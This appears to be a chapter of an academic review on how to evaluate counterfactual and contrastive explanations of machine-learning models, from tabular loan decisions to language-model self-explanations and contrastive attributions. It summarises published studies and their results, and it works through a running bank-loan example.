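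*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) partially checks faithfulness by measuring how often a counterfactual also changes the prediction of a retrained model. A change that relies on accidents in one model's weights is less likely to work on another. The paper also requires realistic images close to the counterfactual to get the same new label.

### Counterfactuals without support in the data

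Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Few past customers owed between 9,400 and 9,600 pounds, and the forest happens to approve the applicant within that range. Below that range, it refuses the loan until the debt falls to 1,250 pounds. "If you had owed 9,500 pounds, you would have got the loan" is valid, changes one feature and is closer than any of the earlier counterfactuals. But if the applicant paid off 1,000 pounds instead of 500, the forest would still refuse the loan.

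Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model classifies correctly, with the same prediction all along the path. If the forest's approvals around 9,500 pounds form an isolated pocket with no real approved customer in it, the counterfactual is unjustified. Their test looks for such pockets in four steps:

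1. Find the nearest correctly classified training case with the other outcome, and draw a ball around the original input that just reaches it.
2. Sample many random points in the ball and keep those for which the model predicts the other outcome.
3. Group points that are close together. The points in the same group as the real case are justified.
4. Search further out until each remaining group either connects to another real case or stops growing. Groups that never connect are unjustified.

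They used random forests on four datasets and repeated the test with a support vector classifier on one of them, which covers Boston house prices. They then ran three counterfactual methods on the cases in which more than a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified.

| Data and model | Cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share unjustified | Justified outputs in high-risk cases, by method |
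|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), forest | 37% | 7% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 6% | 93–100% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 16% | 84–100% |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 27% | 94–98% |

Unjustified counterfactuals were common, but the methods usually avoided them on the real-world housing and recidivism data, even in high-risk cases. The worst figure, 63%, comes from the iris data and is weak evidence, because the average risk there was so low that very few cases can have passed the threshold of a quarter. GrowingSpheres, which minimises distance, never did better than the other two methods. Laugel and colleagues suggest that looking further from the original input helps to avoid the pockets.

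The bank's original formula would always pass this test, because a linear model's approvals form one unbroken region. Laugel and colleagues note that a logistic regression would also always pass.

An unjustified counterfactual can still be faithful to the model. The forest does approve a debt of 9,500 pounds, so the explanation is accurate about the forest, but the bank's records don't support it. It is bad advice for the applicant but very useful to an engineer, who would want to know about the pocket. The justification test does not replace a check for adversarial examples. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples count as justified under their definition.

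### Equally accurate models

Laugel and colleagues also trained a random forest and a support vector classifier on the same flower data. Both had an accuracy of 0.78, but they made questionable predictions in different places. Researchers call models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), several studies have found that counterfactuals generated for one model in such a set often fail on the others.

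Suppose the bank had a second model that was just as good at predicting repayment and approved anyone with a score of at least 2.4:

score = 0.6 × income − 0.4 × debt + 0.3 × years in job

This model would also refuse the applicant, with a score of 2.0. Cutting the debt to 1,250 pounds would raise the score only to 2.35, so the model would still refuse. Earning 14,000 pounds more would raise the score to 2.84, and 2.33 more years in the job would raise it to 2.7, so those two counterfactuals are valid for both models.

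The debt counterfactual is still faithful to the model the bank uses, but the second model casts doubt on the broader claim that debt of 10,000 pounds makes the difference between a bad risk and a good one. Some recourse methods, such as *ElliCE* (2026), therefore work with a whole Rashomon set.

Sometimes the second model would have approved the applicant from the start. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who call this a "crisis of justifiability", because the applicant then has grounds to question whether the refusal was fair and objective. Even a faithful counterfactual for the bank's own model would not reveal this problem.

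Multiplicity also complicates testing a counterfactual on a retrained model. The counterfactual may fail there because it describes a real quirk of the old model, such as the forest's pocket at 9,500 pounds. In that case, the failure is a reason to investigate the old model, and discarding the explanation would hide evidence of the quirk.

### What the model has learned about the target class

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, agree that every valid counterfactual has full fidelity but don't consider this enough. They trained a simple neural network to recognise handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, then used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image that still looked like the 9. Schut and colleagues' method produced something like an adversarial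 example, and Revise a fairly convincing 7. The network was highly confident that all three were 7s, so validity could not show which image best described how the network recognises a 7.

The convincing 7 may not be the most faithful counterfactual, because its realism may come from the generative model that Revise uses rather than the classifier. Someone who saw only this image might believe the classifier had learned what a 7 looks like, when it would also classify an almost unchanged 9 as a 7.

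Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define a faithful counterfactual as one that fits what the model has learned about the target class. To find out what that is, they generate samples from the classifier itself. They start with a random input and repeatedly adjust it to raise the classifier's raw score for the target class, adding some random noise at each step. They then measure how far the counterfactual is from n such samples:

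unfaithfulness = (1/n) Σ d(x′, sampleᵢ)

Their measure of implausibility is the same, except that it uses real training cases from the target class instead of generated samples. The next table gives their results for a dataset of Californian house prices; lower numbers are better. Their own method, ECCCo, penalises counterfactuals that are far from the original, have a low raw score for the target class, or produce uncertain predictions.

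| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | Revise | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | Revise | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |

With the ordinary networks, faithfulness and plausibility conflicted. ECCCo was the most faithful of the three methods, but its counterfactuals were more than three times as implausible as those from Revise. With networks that had also learned to generate realistic data, ECCCo and Revise were about equally faithful, and both produced fairly plausible counterfactuals. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual should be only as plausible as the model permits. An implausible counterfactual may therefore indicate a problem with the model.

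The evidence for ECCCo has some weaknesses. The method optimises nearly the same quantity that the unfaithfulness score measures, which gives it an advantage over the other methods. On the handwritten digits, all five methods scored within a very small range for the simple network, from 0.243 to 0.248. The score also depends on the choice of distance, and it needs the model's gradients, so it does not work for decision trees.

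A more basic difficulty is that the definition is not very informative about the individual case. Suppose the loan formula supplied the raw score and the samples stayed within the range of the bank's records, with incomes up to 100,000 pounds, debts up to 50,000 pounds and up to 40 years in the job. The average sample would have an income of about 81,000 pounds, debts of about 12,000 pounds and 37 years in the job. That describes the sort of person who scores well under the formula, but the applicant wanted to know what would have been enough. Altmeyer and colleagues report that closeness to the original input tends to conflict with both faithfulness and plausibility.

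### Criteria based on uncertainty

We can use the model itself as a standard by generating samples from it or by measuring its uncertainty about the changed input. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as the chance events that affect whether two identical borrowers repay. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data can reduce it.

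They estimate both with an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. Entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible outcomes, gives three quantities:

- total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction
- aleatoric uncertainty = average entropy of the separate predictions
- epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − aleatoric uncertainty

The bank's formula and its equally accurate rival can form a two-model ensemble. If the debt falls to 1,250 pounds, one model puts the chance of approval at 100% and the other at 0%. The average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is epistemic because it comes entirely from the disagreement between the models. If both models had put the chance at 50%, the total would also be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric. Both models put the chance of approval at 100% after 2.33 more years in the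 job, so that counterfactual has no uncertainty of either kind.

Sokol and colleagues, who build on work by Schut and colleagues, use these quantities to restate several criteria.

| Criterion | Version based on uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | low epistemic uncertainty at the changed input |
| Connection to known cases | low epistemic uncertainty around the changed input |
| Clear membership of the new class | low aleatoric uncertainty at the changed input |
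| Robustness | low total uncertainty around the changed input |

Proximity and sparsity still require a distance measure, and people have to specify which features are actionable. Sokol and colleagues tested a method based only on uncertainty against four others on nine datasets, with ensembles of 20 neural networks. It did better on validity and on clear membership of the new class, but poorly on proximity, sparsity and plausibility. Adding a distance term to the formula improved proximity and plausibility but somewhat worsened validity and clarity of class membership.

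Uncertainty estimates are only as good as the models behind them, which limits their appeal as a single replacement for several improvised measures. Sokol and colleagues point out that a linear model becomes more certain as an input moves away from the decision boundary, even where there are no data. The bank's formula would be very certain about an applicant who earned a million pounds, even if the bank had never had such a customer. Low uncertainty also doesn't make an explanation more faithful. The forest approves at 9,500 pounds, so reporting that approval describes the forest faithfully even if a group of forests would disagree about it.

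### When simplification becomes deception

Sullivan argues that choosing a few counterfactuals from many is a simplification, since it treats the others as irrelevant. This is a reply to supporters of counterfactuals, who sometimes say that these explanations cannot be false because they come from the model itself. Simplifying is not wrong in itself. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact, which is untrue but makes almost no difference at low pressure. By contrast, a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution overstated farms' share of the blame because it assumed that emissions from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while emissions from farms travelled much further.

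Sullivan applies an account of idealisation on which a simplification is legitimate if it distorts only things that make no difference to the result. One way to test this is to remove the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the model's decision stays the same. Suppose the applicant takes the debt counterfactual to mean that only debt matters. With a debt of 1,250 pounds and an income of 28,000, the score is 1.9 and the bank refuses the loan, so income matters too. Adding "if nothing else about you had been different" to the explanation would make this misunderstanding less likely.

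What a counterfactual may leave out also depends on its purpose. Sullivan would accept a counterfactual about debt that omits the bank's deduction for people born abroad, provided the bank presents it as advice and makes clear that it is not an explanation of the refusal. A validity check cannot show whether the bank has done so.

### Which checks a claim of faithfulness needs

The two sides disagree partly because they have different claims in mind. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model. The tester must then decide which inputs to compare, what result would support the claim, and how to combine the results. They develop this argument for attributions and for explanations that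 select a few important features, and suggest that a similar analysis may apply to counterfactuals.

Applied to the loan, it gives a different set of checks for each claim.

| Claim | Checks needed besides validity |
|---|---|
| The model would approve this changed application | none |
| Every change in the explanation is necessary | undo each change separately |
| Any debt up to 1,250 pounds would be low enough | query the model throughout that range |
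| Debt was the main reason for the refusal | search for other sufficient changes, including ones the applicant could not make |
| The model's decision here rests on known cases | look for a path to a correctly classified case, and measure epistemic uncertainty |
| This is what the model expects of an approved applicant | compare the changed input with samples generated from the model |
| Lower debt would make the applicant a good risk | try equally accurate models, and test the claim against real repayments |

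The last claim is about borrowers as well as the model, so even a perfectly faithful explanation could not establish it. The table omits plausibility scores because they compare the changed input with the data, not with the model. They can help decide which counterfactual to show someone, but using them to filter out odd results may remove evidence that the model behaves oddly. For similar reasons, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, recommends scoring faithfulness and counterfactual validity separately.

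Kim and colleagues tested whether checking broader claims makes explanations more accurate. A language model explained the actions of other AI models playing Crafter, a survival game. It split each draft explanation into separate claims, tested the doubtful ones by changing the state of the game, and dropped or rewrote any that failed. For example, if a draft said that a player made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the system could remove the iron and check whether the player still made the pickaxe.

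To score an explanation, another language model used it to predict what the player would do in five altered situations. On average, 46% of the predictions were correct with the checks and 17% without them. For questions that asked for a counterfactual, the figures were 35% and 11%. The test had only 41 scenarios, and an explanation that made modest claims could face easier predictions. Even with the checks, more than half of the predictions were wrong, although the system had tested its claims on the model it was explaining.

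## Do the criteria hold for counterfactuals written by language models?

A film review has no fixed list of features and no natural unit of change, unlike a loan application in the bank's records, which has three features that a search can change by measured amounts. Language models can still write counterfactuals for a review, for example by editing a negative one until a classifier labels it positive. To judge these counterfactuals, researchers have kept most of the aims behind the criteria for tabular data but changed the measurements.

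### Measuring a change of words

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its prompts with a one-sentence review that a language model labels negative. The model writes two positive versions of the review in response to two different prompts.

| Version | Text | Word edits | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience. | – | – |
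| First counterfactual | The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising. | 7 | 0.36 |
| Second counterfactual | The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience. | 3 | 0.73 |

Validity applies directly. The tester gives both new versions back to the model, which labels them positive, so both are valid. The label flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes.

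For proximity, Kalyvas and colleagues use the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other:

closeness = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

In the table, an edit replaces, inserts or deletes one word. Distance is the number of edits, so proximity and sparsity become almost the same. Replacing "dull" with "slow" counts the same as replacing it with "brilliant", so many researchers also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. But a counterfactual often has to change the meaning. Turning a report about an election into one about football lowers the similarity score, however few words change.

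Fluency takes the place of plausibility. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word t likely after the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier words))

If a language model gave every word in a text a probability of 1/40, the text's perplexity would be 40. Perplexity can expose garbled sentences, but a review that praises an actor who isn't in the film may still be fluent. Perplexity also varies with the language and the model that computes it. This matters for work such as *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), which scores counterfactuals in six languages, from English to Swahili, by label flips, perplexity and similarity.

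The second counterfactual is closer to the original than the first, but it may not be the closest possible. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the review has about 330,000 one-word replacements and nearly 50 billion two-word replacements, too many to test them all. A tester can still look for unnecessary edits by undoing each one separately, for example by restoring "predictable".

### Writing counterfactuals for another classifier

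A language model can write counterfactuals for a separate classifier, or it can state what would have changed its own answer. Only the second task requires the model to predict its own behavior. In the first, it can propose an edit, and running the classifier on the edited input shows whether the edit works.

iFlip, a method from Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, makes use of this. A language model writes a counterfactual and the classifier labels it. If the label is still wrong, the language model tries again with some feedback, which may be the classifier's confidence, a list of words with large attributions, or a written critique. The loop stops at the first success or after a fixed number of attempts.

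Wang, Wang and Feldhus compared iFlip with three other methods. FIZLE only asks the language model for a minimal edit, CGG also tells it which quarter of the words have the largest attributions, and Causal What-Ifs has it revise its own work without outside feedback. The classifier was BERT, a small language model. It labelled film reviews by sentiment, news articles by topic, and pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows results when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the counterfactuals. For the sentence pairs, it edited the first sentence.

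| Method | Reviews flipped | News flipped | Sentence pairs flipped | Similarity (news) | Perplexity (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 89% | 53% | 31% | 0.69 | 122 |
| FIZLE | 92% | 42% | 40% | 0.71 | 57 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92% | 64% | 37% | 0.46 | 44 |
| iFlip with written critiques | 100% | 90% | 57% | 0.53 | 64 |

Averaged over all experiments, iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% relative to the other methods and lowered similarity by about 5%. Much of the higher flip rate seems to come from having several attempts. When a smaller model, OLMo2-7B, wrote the counterfactuals, FIZLE flipped the label of 31% of the news articles. Repeated attempts flipped 74% without feedback, 74% with written critiques and 79% with feedback that pointed to randomly chosen words. iFlip also optimises the flip rate directly, since its loop stops when the label flips. A fairer comparison would give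 every method the same number of queries to the classifier.

### Language models as judges

Wang, Wang and Feldhus also had three people and three language models rate counterfactuals for ten news articles on six-point scales for completeness, satisfaction and feasibility, adapted partly from Domnich and colleagues. People gave iFlip an average of 5.13 for satisfaction, compared with 2.93 for FIZLE and 2.67 for CGG. The language models also rated iFlip highest, at 4.47, compared with 3.07 for FIZLE and 3.10 for CGG. Agreement between the people and the language models was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

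Such agreement is easier to reach when one method is far better than the others. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller difference, testing whether explanations get worse after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Their 48 participants rated explanations for trustworthiness and coherence. The language model judges mostly agreed with one another, but their agreement with people was weak or negative, and never statistically significant. Agreement with people was worst for counterfactuals, where quantisation lowered quality by only 1.3%. A judge that can identify a clearly inferior method may therefore not help in choosing between two good ones.

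Judges also have trouble deciding whether an edit has changed the correct label, although this question sounds more objective. Changing the correct label is different from changing the model's prediction. If replacing a film's title makes a classifier call a hostile review positive, the edit is a valid counterfactual explanation, but the review is still negative. Researchers who want counterfactuals as extra training data need the correct label to change.

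Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, compared 15 judge models with the labels that 90 people chose. Even the best judges' flip rates differed from people's by nearly 23 percentage points on average. For counterfactuals written by one model, people found that the label had changed in 62% of film reviews, while the judges found changes in 84% to 88%. People found changes in every sentence pair, but the judges found them in only 56% to 72%. Classifiers trained on the same datasets were the most accurate at the original task but often among the furthest from people's judgements.

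None of this affects validity as a test of an explanation, because the tester can query the model being explained. A label from another model cannot replace that query.

### Models that explain their own answers

When a model writes a counterfactual for its own answer, the tester has to check it in a new conversation, as Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) show in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* They tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, covering decisions about people, sentiment, relations between sentences, and school mathematics. For each answer, the model had to rewrite the input so that its answer would change to a specified alternative.

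In one mathematics problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans and then doubles the total weight. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. To make the answer 25, it changed the first amount to 3 pounds, but that gives 22, and 3.5 pounds would have given 25. When it solved the new problem afresh, it answered 26.

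With a basic prompt that asked only for the rewritten input, six of the seven models produced valid counterfactuals for at least 84% of film reviews, but none exceeded 13% on the mathematics problems. When the earlier conversation stayed in the context, validity on these problems rose from 6% to 85% for Gemma 2 27B and from 0% to 86% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. That conversation contained the target answer, so the models may just have repeated it. The low figures in new conversations depend on arithmetic ability as well as self-knowledge, since a model with accurate self-knowledge will still fail if it makes arithmetic mistakes. A second prompt asked models to identify the parts of the input behind their answer and change only those. It raised the Mistral model's validity on the mathematics problems to more than 70% in new conversations, but no other model exceeded 10%.

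These experiments measured how much of the text changed but not how much had to change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found a way to measure both. They described small tables in words and asked models to predict a person's income from age and education, a house's price from its size and rooms, or heart disease from four features. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could collect the model's answer to every one and find the nearest true counterfactual. They then calculated:

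excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest valid one

The seven models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, o3's counterfactuals were always valid, but they went further than necessary. The excess Gower distance, on a scale where 1 is the width of the whole dataset, was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To make a house expensive, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

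When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, o3's excess distance fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, but only about 40% of its counterfactuals were valid. Across all seven models, average validity on the income task dropped from 97% to 36%. The bank would be doing the same if it told the applicant to earn 100,000 pounds and owe nothing, and then, when asked for a smaller change, suggested owing 9,000 pounds instead of 10,000. The first change is far more than the applicant needs, and the second leaves the score at 1.38, which does not change the decision.

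The excess distances are small partly because Mayne, Kearns and colleagues average them over valid counterfactuals only, and a small edit is most likely to be valid when the input was already near the boundary. Finding a nearest valid counterfactual is a stricter test. With the second prompt, the models did so 15% of the time on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for these failures. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were stable, since 91% of its invalid counterfactuals on the income task stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. The best models didn't struggle to judge distance either, as o3 always picked the nearest of four candidates in a separate test. A more likely explanation is that models don't predict their own answers. None of 30 samples of written reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model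 included an attempt to predict how it would label its own counterfactual. Instructing the model to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

In more recent work, larger models tend to produce more valid counterfactuals. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and sentence pairs. The smallest Llama model's counterfactuals changed its own label on 4% of the reviews and the largest model's on 89%. Across all the experiments, validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results with the basic prompt, the larger of two related models had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons, although they write that smaller models tended to do better. Kalyvas and colleagues used only tasks with two labels, however. On a task with four news topics, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues found a flip rate of 35%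 for Qwen 2.5 7B but 29% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

Model size had much less effect on closeness. Kalyvas and colleagues could not measure excess distance on ordinary text, so their results do not show whether larger models avoid the conflict that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found. Kalyvas and colleagues did measure whether edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence. Asking models to list the important words first usually improved this score and closeness, but did not consistently improve the flip rate. Because the score measures agreement with human reasoning, an edit that revealed a model's reliance on an irrelevant word would score poorly.

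### Predicting answers to altered questions

A model's explanation of its own answer can be tested with altered inputs even if the explanation doesn't contain one. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed counterfactual simulatability, a measure of how well an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to altered questions. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

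They score an explanation in two ways:

- precision: the share of altered questions for which people's expectation matches the model's answer, leaving out questions the explanation doesn't settle;
- generality: one minus the average similarity between the questions it does settle.

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to write explanations that people like may not improve precision.

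A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people could predict the answers without the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, collected predictions before and after showing the explanation. Accuracy improved for both people and language model judges, by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The gain also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. When they added helpful facts, the stronger judge already predicted 63% of the answers without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-stage test to compare models' own explanations with feature attributions put into words.

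The broadest test of newer models is Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. It covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly real records that differ in one or two features. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the answers, and the score adjusts for how much they could improve:

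normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An increase from 70% to 80% would be a gain of one third, because it closes a third of the gap to 100%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped 2 to 4 points more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not intervening, but chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

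These results are compatible with the failures that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found in 2025. An explanation that mentions age can help someone predict the answer for a much older patient without showing at what age the answer changes. To write a minimal counterfactual, a model has to find that age. The newer study did not test this, so its gains are not evidence that models can do it.

### Which criteria carry over

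Validity still holds as a criterion, provided the tester queries the model being explained in a new conversation. Proximity is still a sensible aim, but in free text researchers can use it only to rank the counterfactuals they have found. Tests of whether a model can identify its own decision boundary need a set of inputs that researchers can list in full. A fluency score is not enough to assess plausibility, which needs a further check, such as a review by someone who knows the subject.

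Actionability depends on what the text describes. A reader of the film review can't make the film less dull, and its writer has no reason to want a positive label. The feasibility scale in the iFlip study is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because a reader can't act on an edit that changes a world news article into a sports article. Participants may have been rating how natural the edits looked instead.

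If the loan applicant applied by letter, actionability would matter again. The applicant could act on a change from "I owe 10,000 pounds" to "I owe 1,250 pounds" by paying off debt. Changing "I'd like a loan" to "I wish to apply for a loan" would be even easier, but if that reversed the decision, the bank's model would be faulty and need repair.

Simulatability is the most useful addition because it tests what a reader learns beyond the one altered text. So far, these studies have applied it only to reasons and attributions expressed in words. Researchers still need to test whether reading a model's own counterfactual helps people predict its other answers.

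## Do contrastive explanations need the same criteria as counterfactuals?

Reviews often put counterfactual and contrastive explanations in one category, although only counterfactuals require a changed input. A contrastive explanation can also be a set of features, a list of scores or a sentence. These forms involve different claims about the model, so they need different tests.

### Pertinent positives and negatives

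A doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia in a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever because the patient has no sputum or chills. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) produce explanations like this for neural networks in *Explanations based on the Missing*. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself for the model's decision. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the decision, so its absence is part of the reason for the decision.

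To find a pertinent negative, the method looks for the addition δ to the input x that minimises:

c · loss + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The loss is low when the model scores another class above the original. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few features, and the last uses an autoencoder, AE, to keep the result realistic. The weights are c, β and γ. This is a counterfactual search that can only add to the input. For a pertinent positive, the method searches for a small part of the input that is enough on its own for the model to predict the original class.

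The searches for pertinent positives and pertinent negatives both depend on what counts as absent. In an image of a handwritten digit, black pixels count as absent, but a loan application has no obvious equivalent. If zero counts as absent, an empty application scores 0 and the bank refuses it, so the pertinent positive is empty. The pertinent negative could add income or years in the job, but could not reduce the debt.

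If the average applicant's values count as absent instead, two years in the job is a pertinent positive, because an otherwise average applicant with two years scores 1.8. Moving away from the average counts as an addition, so the search can lower the debt to 1,250 pounds but cannot raise the income towards the average. Deletion tests depend on a similar choice of replacement value.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on digits, company invoices and brain scans. Every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. The result for the negatives was guaranteed, because the search selects only from additions that have already changed the class.

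They also asked experts to judge explanations for 45 invoices that a model had classed as low, medium or high risk. The experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, compared with 86.6% of the explanations from LIME and 88.2% of those from layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method. The difference between pertinent positives and layer-wise relevance propagation is about one invoice.

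Validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility all apply to pertinent negatives. Actionability applies only if someone wants the other outcome. For one low-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was a supplier in a high-risk country, which nobody would want to bring about. For a high-risk invoice, it was the supplier's missing company registration and business identification number, which the supplier could fix.

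A pertinent positive must preserve the model's decision, so it needs the opposite of the validity test used for counterfactuals. Being closer to the original input doesn't make it better either, because the whole input would match perfectly and explain nothing. Plausibility can still matter, and *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) proposes an algorithm for finding plausible pertinent positives.

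### Why this word and not that one

Attributions can be contrastive too. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 predicts "barking". An ordinary attribution tends to highlight the last word, "from", which helps to explain why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking" instead of "crying". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, therefore subtract the effect of each input word on the foil from its effect on the fact:

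score of word i = [q(fact | x) − q(fact | x without i)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without i)]

Here q is the model's output for a possible next word. Suppose that erasing "from" lowers the outputs for "barking" and "crying" by 5 each, while erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 and raises "crying" by 1. Subtracting the drop for "crying" from the drop for "barking" gives contrastive scores of 0 for "from" and 4 for "dog". Yin and Neubig make the same subtraction in two methods that use gradients instead of erasing words.

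They tested the scores on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself". They ranked the input words by score and took the inverse of the rank of the first correct one, so 1 is perfect. For sentences of this type, making the erasure method contrastive raised its average from 0.73 to 0.95.

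In their full GPT-2 results, the contrastive version did better in 23 of 33 comparisons across three methods and 11 sentence types. All ten exceptions come from four sentence types in which the evidence is usually right before the predicted word, as in "Phillip was lifting this mouse". For that type, making the erasure method contrastive lowered its average from 0.63 to 0.35, below the 0.44 for random scores. Ordinary attributions often highlight the preceding word, so they may do well on these sentences for reasons unrelated to the grammar.

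*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses the same kind of test for a later method. In such tests, a faithful attribution scores low if the model relies on words a grammarian would not choose.

Yin and Neubig also ran a user study, in which ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The 4,000 guesses covered five conditions.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
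|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient-based, ordinary | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient-based, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Making the attributions contrastive added about 12 or 13 correct guesses out of 800, an effect at the threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.050). When GPT-2's prediction was wrong, accuracy was 52% even with contrastive explanations, barely better than chance. The students also saw the explanation while they guessed, so the study did not test whether they could predict the model's behaviour in new cases.

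### Sensitivity to the foil

An attribution that claims to explain why the model chose the fact rather than a particular foil should change when a different foil makes different evidence relevant. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, isolate the evidence relevant to a given foil inside a neural classifier. The final layer scores each class by multiplying that class's weights w by an internal representation h of the input, so the fact scores higher than the foil exactly when (w_fact − w_foil) · h is positive. Jacovi and colleagues keep only the part of h along w_fact − w_foil, since the rest supports both classes equally.

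They then remove a feature and measure how much the preference changes:

p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)) − p̃(fact) / (p̃(fact) + p̃(foil))

Here p is the probability before the removal and p̃ the probability after it. One of their classifiers judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. When the classifier answered "implies", removing the information that the sentences shared words changed its preference for "implies" over "neither" by 0.433, but its preference for "implies" over "contradicts" by only 0.006. The shared words were evidence against the foil "neither" but almost irrelevant to the foil "contradicts", a difference that a single non-contrastive score would not show.

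Subtracting the two effects, as Yin and Neubig do, does not always make an attribution contrastive. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) points out that the foil hardly affects the result if the fact is far more probable, for example if the model gives the fact a probability of 0.90 and the foil 0.01.

| Masked part | Fact | Foil | Ordinary score | Difference score | Relative score |
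|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.100 |

The relative score comes from Jacovi and colleagues. Only B makes the foil more likely, but the difference score and the ordinary score both rank A first.

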